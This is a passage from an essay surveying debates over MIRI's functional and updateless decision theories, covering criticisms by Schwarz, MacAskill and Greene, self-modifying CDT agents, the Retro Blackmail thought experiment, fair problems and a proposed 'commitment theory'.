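Schwarz complained in his referee report that the FDT paper mentioned neither Fisher's theory nor *Morals by Agreement*. The online version of the paper lists forerunners, including Spohn, Meacham and a later work by Gauthier, but not Fisher.

The algorithm view is more plausibly new. A disposition belongs to one agent, so an agent who imagines having a different one has no reason to imagine a change in a distant program that merely runs the same code. But a reader of Schwarz's report pointed to a precedent, a 1991 paper by the philosopher John Leslie. The paper argued that if you have a perfect clone and kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone kills one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem. MIRI then tried to make the result of a calculation a variable in the agent's model, and discovered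 through agents that search for proofs how badly that can go wrong.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves made the opposite complaint, that MIRI's theories are the imprecise ones. She said in an interview that functional, timeless and updateless decision theory were much less clear than CDT and EDT, because nobody had written them up as rigorously. She couldn't tell whether they were real competitors or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

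This is a fair criticism of FDT, whose formula needs a graph that nobody knows how to construct. It is less fair to the proof-searching agents, which their designers specified precisely enough to prove theorems about. But those agents operate in tiny worlds whose complete source code they have. For situations that people face, CDT is better specified, because Pearl and others have worked out how to learn causes from data.

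### Dai's assessment

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought turned one big open problem, Newcomb's, into many, instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance. He was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

His list of open problems includes selfish values, which UDT can't represent and humans seem to have, and the question of how people could use a theory that assumes access to one's own source code. In another problem, which he calls "2TDT-1CDT", most members of a population follow timeless decision theory, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once.

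With the payoffs used earlier, let *c* be the share who follow CDT. If the TDT agents cooperate, each averages 2(1 − *c*). If everyone defected, each would get 1, so the TDT agents cooperate as long as *c* is below one half. A CDT agent defects and averages 3(1 − *c*) + *c* = 3 − 2*c*, which is 1 more than a TDT agent gets. When a tenth of the population follows CDT, CDT agents average 2.8 and TDT agents average 1.8. One-boxers often object that two-boxers end up poorer, and here two-boxers can raise the same objection against TDT.

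Dai wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems on his list. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In his 2026 comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he wrote that progress in decision theory was "significantly stalled". He explained that he hadn't objected when FDT became better known than UDT because he had expected fairly rapid progress, so it hardly mattered which version got published as long as it drew people to the subject.

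## Judging acts or building procedures

Academic philosophers may have taken little interest in MIRI's theories because they and MIRI are answering different questions. A philosopher usually asks which choices are rational, while someone designing a machine asks what steps it should follow to choose. MacAskill raises this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using two terms from moral philosophy. A *criterion of rightness* is a standard for which acts are rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. A *decision procedure* is the steps an agent follows to make a choice.

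He illustrates the difference with chess. A player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will probably lose if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early on and valuing a rook above a bishop. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and still advise people to follow simple rules, such as almost never lying.

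CDT can be a criterion in the same way. Writing a program is an act with effects. Suppose a programmer accepts CDT, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem will read her program before filling the boxes. A program that takes one box will earn $990,000 on average, and one that takes both will earn $11,000. Her choice of program causes that difference, so CDT recommends writing the one-box program. When the program later leaves $1,000 behind, she can call its act irrational and still be glad she wrote it. Philosophers call a criterion *self-effacing* if it sometimes recommends that people reason by something else.

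In 2019 a reader on an internet forum asked Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, why academics seemed so sceptical of MIRI's decision theory. Shlegeris wondered whether the sceptics would agree that nobody should build a CDT agent. A participant who leaned towards CDT did agree, and knew a few others who favoured CDT but didn't want AI systems to follow it consistently. This participant proposed the label R_CDT for the claim that an act is rational only if it can be expected to cause the most value, and P_CDT for the procedure of always choosing such acts. Philosophers mostly argue about claims like R_CDT, while AI safety researchers mostly discuss procedures like P_CDT.

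MIRI's own papers encouraged the confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT as a "normative principle for action", and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in a philosophy journal, presents it as an alternative to the leading theories of rational action. Philosophers naturally judged it as a criterion for which acts are rational.

In an interview, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning was real, and that it divided MIRI's circle as well as philosophers. But he thought the dispute about updating was largely about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right". He expected nearly everyone to reject CDT when asked how to build an AI, though he admitted that philosophers probably don't think about that question much. He also thought most causal theorists would agree that they ought to turn themselves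 into people who don't always do what is right under CDT, if they could.

MacAskill would extend CDT to cover both questions. His "global" version assesses acts, rules and characters separately, each by its own expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right kind of person to be, for example because others can tell what you are like and treat you accordingly. This matches much of MIRI's advice, but only where a person's character has effects. Being a cooperator doesn't influence a distant twin who was copied from you last week, so under global CDT the twin gives you no reason to be one.

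### One question or two?

Another participant in the 2019 discussion, who defended MIRI's work, denied that there were two questions. On this view, the standards for a good decision are the same in a brain and a computer, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. MIRI was also more interested in the standards than in the steps an agent follows. According to this participant, FDT has "functional" in its name, rather than "algorithmic", because it concerns which choice the agent makes, not how the agent computes it. Philosophers sometimes propose procedures, as Joyce did for Death in Damascus.

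The same participant placed MIRI in a philosophical tradition that judges decision theories by how well their followers do. Greene (2018) traces this tradition through David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham in *Success-First Decision Theories*. In Meacham's version, we have some reason to favour one theory over another if we expect people who use it to be generally richer than people who use the other.

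Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who changes one thing, controls for everything else and looks at the result. He uses Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, which has no boxes. A psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. One experiment varies the act and controls for the deposit, and people who accept end up $1,000 richer than if they had refused. Another varies people's decision theory before the psychologist examines them, and those whose theory leads them to refuse usually end up with the million.

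Both experiments measure causes and effects correctly. Greene concludes that the two sides disagree about what to vary, and that treating this as a dispute about expected utility is a distraction. He favours varying the theory, because it seems odd that being rational should hold someone back once we have removed differences in beliefs, abilities and luck. According to a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the book that contains his chapter, most of its contributors take the orthodox view that rationality applies first to choices, while Greene and Chrisoula Andreou explore applying it first to dispositions to choose. MIRI's approach therefore has some support among philosophers. But a causal theorist can accept the results of both experiments and deny that the second one measures rationality.

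Varying the theory also raises the question of when the experiment begins. Under Gauthier's rule, as Greene generalises it, an agent does whatever it would have been best to plan on doing at some earlier time, but the rule doesn't specify which time. McClennen uses the moment when the agent actually made a resolution, so someone who first hears about the predictor after the prediction takes both boxes. Meacham asks what the agent would have bound herself to do given her very first beliefs. If she reasons causally, she then has to estimate, without any evidence, whether the prediction has already happened. Planning to take one box gains her $1,000,000 if it hasn't and costs her $1,000 if it has. With a nearly perfect predictor, she should plan to take both boxes if she thinks there is less than about a 0.1% chance that the prediction is still to come. Greene thinks FDT might avoid this difficulty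 because it doesn't rely on time, but he doesn't argue that it succeeds.

Gauthier himself had moderated his view by 1993, holding that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's payment to his driver passes this test, because he would have died in the desert if he had never planned to pay. Retaliating after a threat has failed to deter anyone does not pass, because it leaves the person who made the threat worse off than if she had never made it.

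### Would a CDT agent repair itself?

If even causal theorists wouldn't want a machine to keep following CDT, perhaps its designers could start it with CDT and let it improve itself. A CDT agent would sometimes have good reason to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering such an agent two binding commitments. One is to take only box B, and it takes effect before the prediction. The agent would accept it because it makes the million more likely. The other is to abstain from smoking in the lesion problem, which the agent would reject because abstaining has no effect on cancer.

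Soares and Fallenstein argue that such repairs would stop short of a satisfactory theory. They consider a CDT agent in this sequence of events:

1. The agent can rewrite its own code.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy can rewrite its own code.
4. The two copies play the prisoner's dilemma once.

At the first step, whatever the agent writes will end up in both copies. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, each will get 2. If it doesn't, both will defect and get 1. The rewriting causes the improvement, so CDT recommends it.

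If the agent misses that chance, each copy can change only itself at the third step. A copy gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so neither rewrites itself, and both get 1. If one copy did rewrite itself, so would the other, but CDT ignores that connection because it isn't causal.

The agent wants the same things throughout and faces the same game, yet CDT recommends opposite choices at the two steps. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing hypotheticals its *optimization target*. A CDT agent's target changes because its choices can affect less as time passes. At any moment, the agent would like to stop this change by turning itself into an agent that always does what would have looked best from that moment.

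MIRI's circle calls the result "son of CDT". If an agent makes this change on Tuesday, it will cooperate with a copy made on Wednesday but defect against one made on Monday, even if both are equally certain to choose as it does. The defender of MIRI in the 2019 discussion thought an agent that had accepted so much of UDT might as well adopt all of it. The participant who leaned towards CDT didn't think an ugly procedure counted against the criterion that recommended it. A causal theorist can add that the date isn't arbitrary, because rewriting yourself on Tuesday affects only what happens afterwards.

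### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent can lose money because of when it rewrites itself. They begin with an ordinary case of blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost her and a wealthy artificial agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is confident, from reading the agent's code, that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent at least $50 million, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. But if the agent can rewrite itself before she gets its code, it will make itself refuse, and she will leave it alone.

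In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before she decides what to do. She knows about this chance and predicts from the original code how the agent will use it. An agent that was going to make itself refuse would be safe, because she would predict the refusal.

A CDT agent reasons that she will reach her conclusion from code she already has, so nothing it does now can change that conclusion. Let *r* be the probability that she releases the virus:

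- Make itself refuse: expected loss of *r* × $150 million
- Leave itself alone and pay if necessary: expected loss of *r* × $100 million

As long as *r* is above zero, the agent expects to lose less by not modifying itself. The researcher works this out, releases the virus and collects her money. The agent couldn't have escaped by acting sooner, because its original code existed before it made any decision, and any successor it designs will also treat predictions from that code as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of being blackmailed might pay $49 million to prevent someone from installing a patch that would make it refuse.

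This is a strong argument against leaving the choice of decision theory to the machine. It is weaker against CDT as a criterion, because the programmer wrote the code before the researcher obtained it. A programmer who accepts CDT and foresees the danger will write a program that refuses, which will cause the researcher to leave it alone.

But the programmer can face the same problem if the researcher predicts what kind of program she will write before she starts, and won't look at the code. She can't influence that prediction, so the two expected losses above apply to her, and CDT recommends writing a program that pays. FDT recommends writing one that refuses, provided that the prediction depended on her decision function. Christiano's expectation that nearly everyone would agree about how to build an AI therefore holds only when the relevant predictions are made after the AI is built. In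 the 2019 discussion, the participant who leaned towards CDT also came to suspect that the theories might sometimes disagree about design.

That participant accepted that being self-effacing counts somewhat against CDT, but said moral philosophers rarely treat it as a decisive objection to a theory. FDT and UDT seemed to have a worse fault: under them, it is sometimes rational to do something that will definitely make things worse, as in Bomb. The defender of MIRI replied that a CDT agent who could rewrite itself would stop following the rule "don't make things worse", because following it as a policy makes things worse. Both descriptions are accurate, and the first participant admitted to having only an intuition about which fault mattered more. Someone else asked whether there was anything left to argue about.

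Schwarz proposes a different repair, which is to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma cares about the other's payoff as much as her own. Adding the two payoffs gives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns, so CDT recommends it. Likewise, a vengeful CDT agent will refuse to pay the researcher if it values her $150 million loss at more than the $50 million it would save by paying. This works even in Retro Blackmail, if the spite was in the original code. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. The drawback of his method is that a designer who wants the machine to pursue particular goals has to give it other goals as well, and a spiteful machine may act on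 its spite when there is nobody to deter.

### Which problems are fair?

Anyone who judges decision theories by how well their followers do must exclude problems that reward agents just for using a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would get rich if a predictor paid only them, but nobody would call the theory rational. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to whether people take one box, whatever their reasons.

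Greene similarly requires problems to be *theory-extensional*, meaning that the rewards must not essentially depend on which decision theory the agent uses. If someone poisoned every patient who took a new flu drug, we couldn't learn from the deaths how well the drug treats flu. Greene also excludes predictions made before an agent was born, because he thinks they test whatever produced the agent rather than how the agent decides. It is unclear what this implies for Retro Blackmail, where the researcher reads code that a programmer wrote and that is also the agent's way of deciding.

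Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair problem isn't finished. Suppose a game pays $100 to anyone who presses a different button from a copy of an FDT agent. The payment depends only on which button the player presses, but an FDT agent can never win, while a CDT agent might. It seems fairer to make the CDT agent play against a copy of itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to convert problems like this in general. They say only that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT loses.

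Schwarz asks what "depends only on its behaviour" means. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what people win also depends on the contents of box B, which they don't control. If "depends" means that the behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

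Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone would be pleased to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide books about the correct theory of rationality from her in case she believed them. MacAskill answers that the theory you should want for your daughter depends on what the world is like. If the predictor died long ago and you know what is in the boxes but your daughter doesn't, you should hope that she follows CDT and takes both boxes. If people burn followers of FDT at the stake, you should hope that she follows any other theory.

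### Comparing winnings requires an "if"

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* takes this further and argues that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best. To call one theory better than another is to claim that an agent would do better *if* it chose differently, and the essay lists eight ways to make that claim precise. Applying three of them to two earlier problems produces three different winners:

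| What the comparison changes | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| A miracle alters the agent's act at the moment of choice | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Nothing; it compares people who in fact chose differently | One box | Abstain |
| A miracle alters the agent's program when someone first writes it | One box | Smoke |

CDT, EDT and FDT each recommend the choice that wins the most under that theory's own reading of "if", so comparing winnings can't be a neutral test of which reading is right.

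The essay also warns against trusting intuition in these cases. Its example is a "Floating Decision Theory", which agrees with CDT except that it tells anyone who falls off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be much better than falling, but it isn't possible. In the essay's view, taking a different number of boxes is just as impossible for someone whose choice is perfectly predictable. One commenter replied that a decision theory is meant to rank the options an agent has, and that floating would be the best choice if it were one of them. That is a fair defence of decision theories in general, but it doesn't settle which impossible acts an agent may treat as options.

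Another commenter compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People had many ways of thinking about metals and mixtures, and none might have seemed best overall until chemists found one that was far more useful than the rest. A third commenter replied that this comparison suits people who want to build useful agents, but that most arguments about decision theory seem to assume an independent fact about what is rational.

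People can still have questions to debate after they have said exactly what they want from a decision theory, so the essay's claim that nothing is left to debate is too strong. MIRI's researchers could agree to look for the program whose creation would have the best results and still need to know how it should avoid spurious proofs, what prior it should start with, and how to tell which parts of the world depend on its output.

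### A theory of commitment

In July 2026 an essay proposed to end the dispute by giving MIRI's subject a new name. Decision theory would still cover which choices are rational, while *commitment theory* would cover how an agent should bind its future self to choices that may be irrational when the time comes. The essay recommends making a single "great commitment" as soon as possible, which is to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver who rescues her from the desert, even though she thinks she would gain by walking away.

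The essay claims that this leads to the same choices as FDT without requiring anyone to say that they can change the past, or that it is rational to pick up a live bomb. People already bind themselves in small ways, such as resolving at night to get up early. The essay concedes that it is a question for psychology whether anyone could keep such a resolution when it meant burning to death. Its author finds the new framing useful but doesn't ultimately accept it, because he thinks nobody can avoid the metaphysics for long.

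The proposal fits Christiano's view that the dispute about updating is largely about words, but it doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. An agent still needs an interpretation of "if" to know what it "would have been good" to commit to. Suppose it is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against a distant program that already resembles it closely. Committing to cooperate looks good under EDT, because it is evidence that the other program will cooperate too, but it looks like a pure loss under CDT. The essay treats this as a separate matter and doesn't try to resolve it.

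It also calls the great commitment good by definition, but for a causal agent that is true only with respect to predictions that haven't been made yet. The essay answers that almost nobody has modelled a person closely enough to foresee whether she would make the commitment, so older predictions hardly matter for humans. They can matter a great deal for a program if someone has kept its original code. In Retro Blackmail, the great commitment would include refusing to pay, and a CDT agent might spend $49 million to avoid that change.
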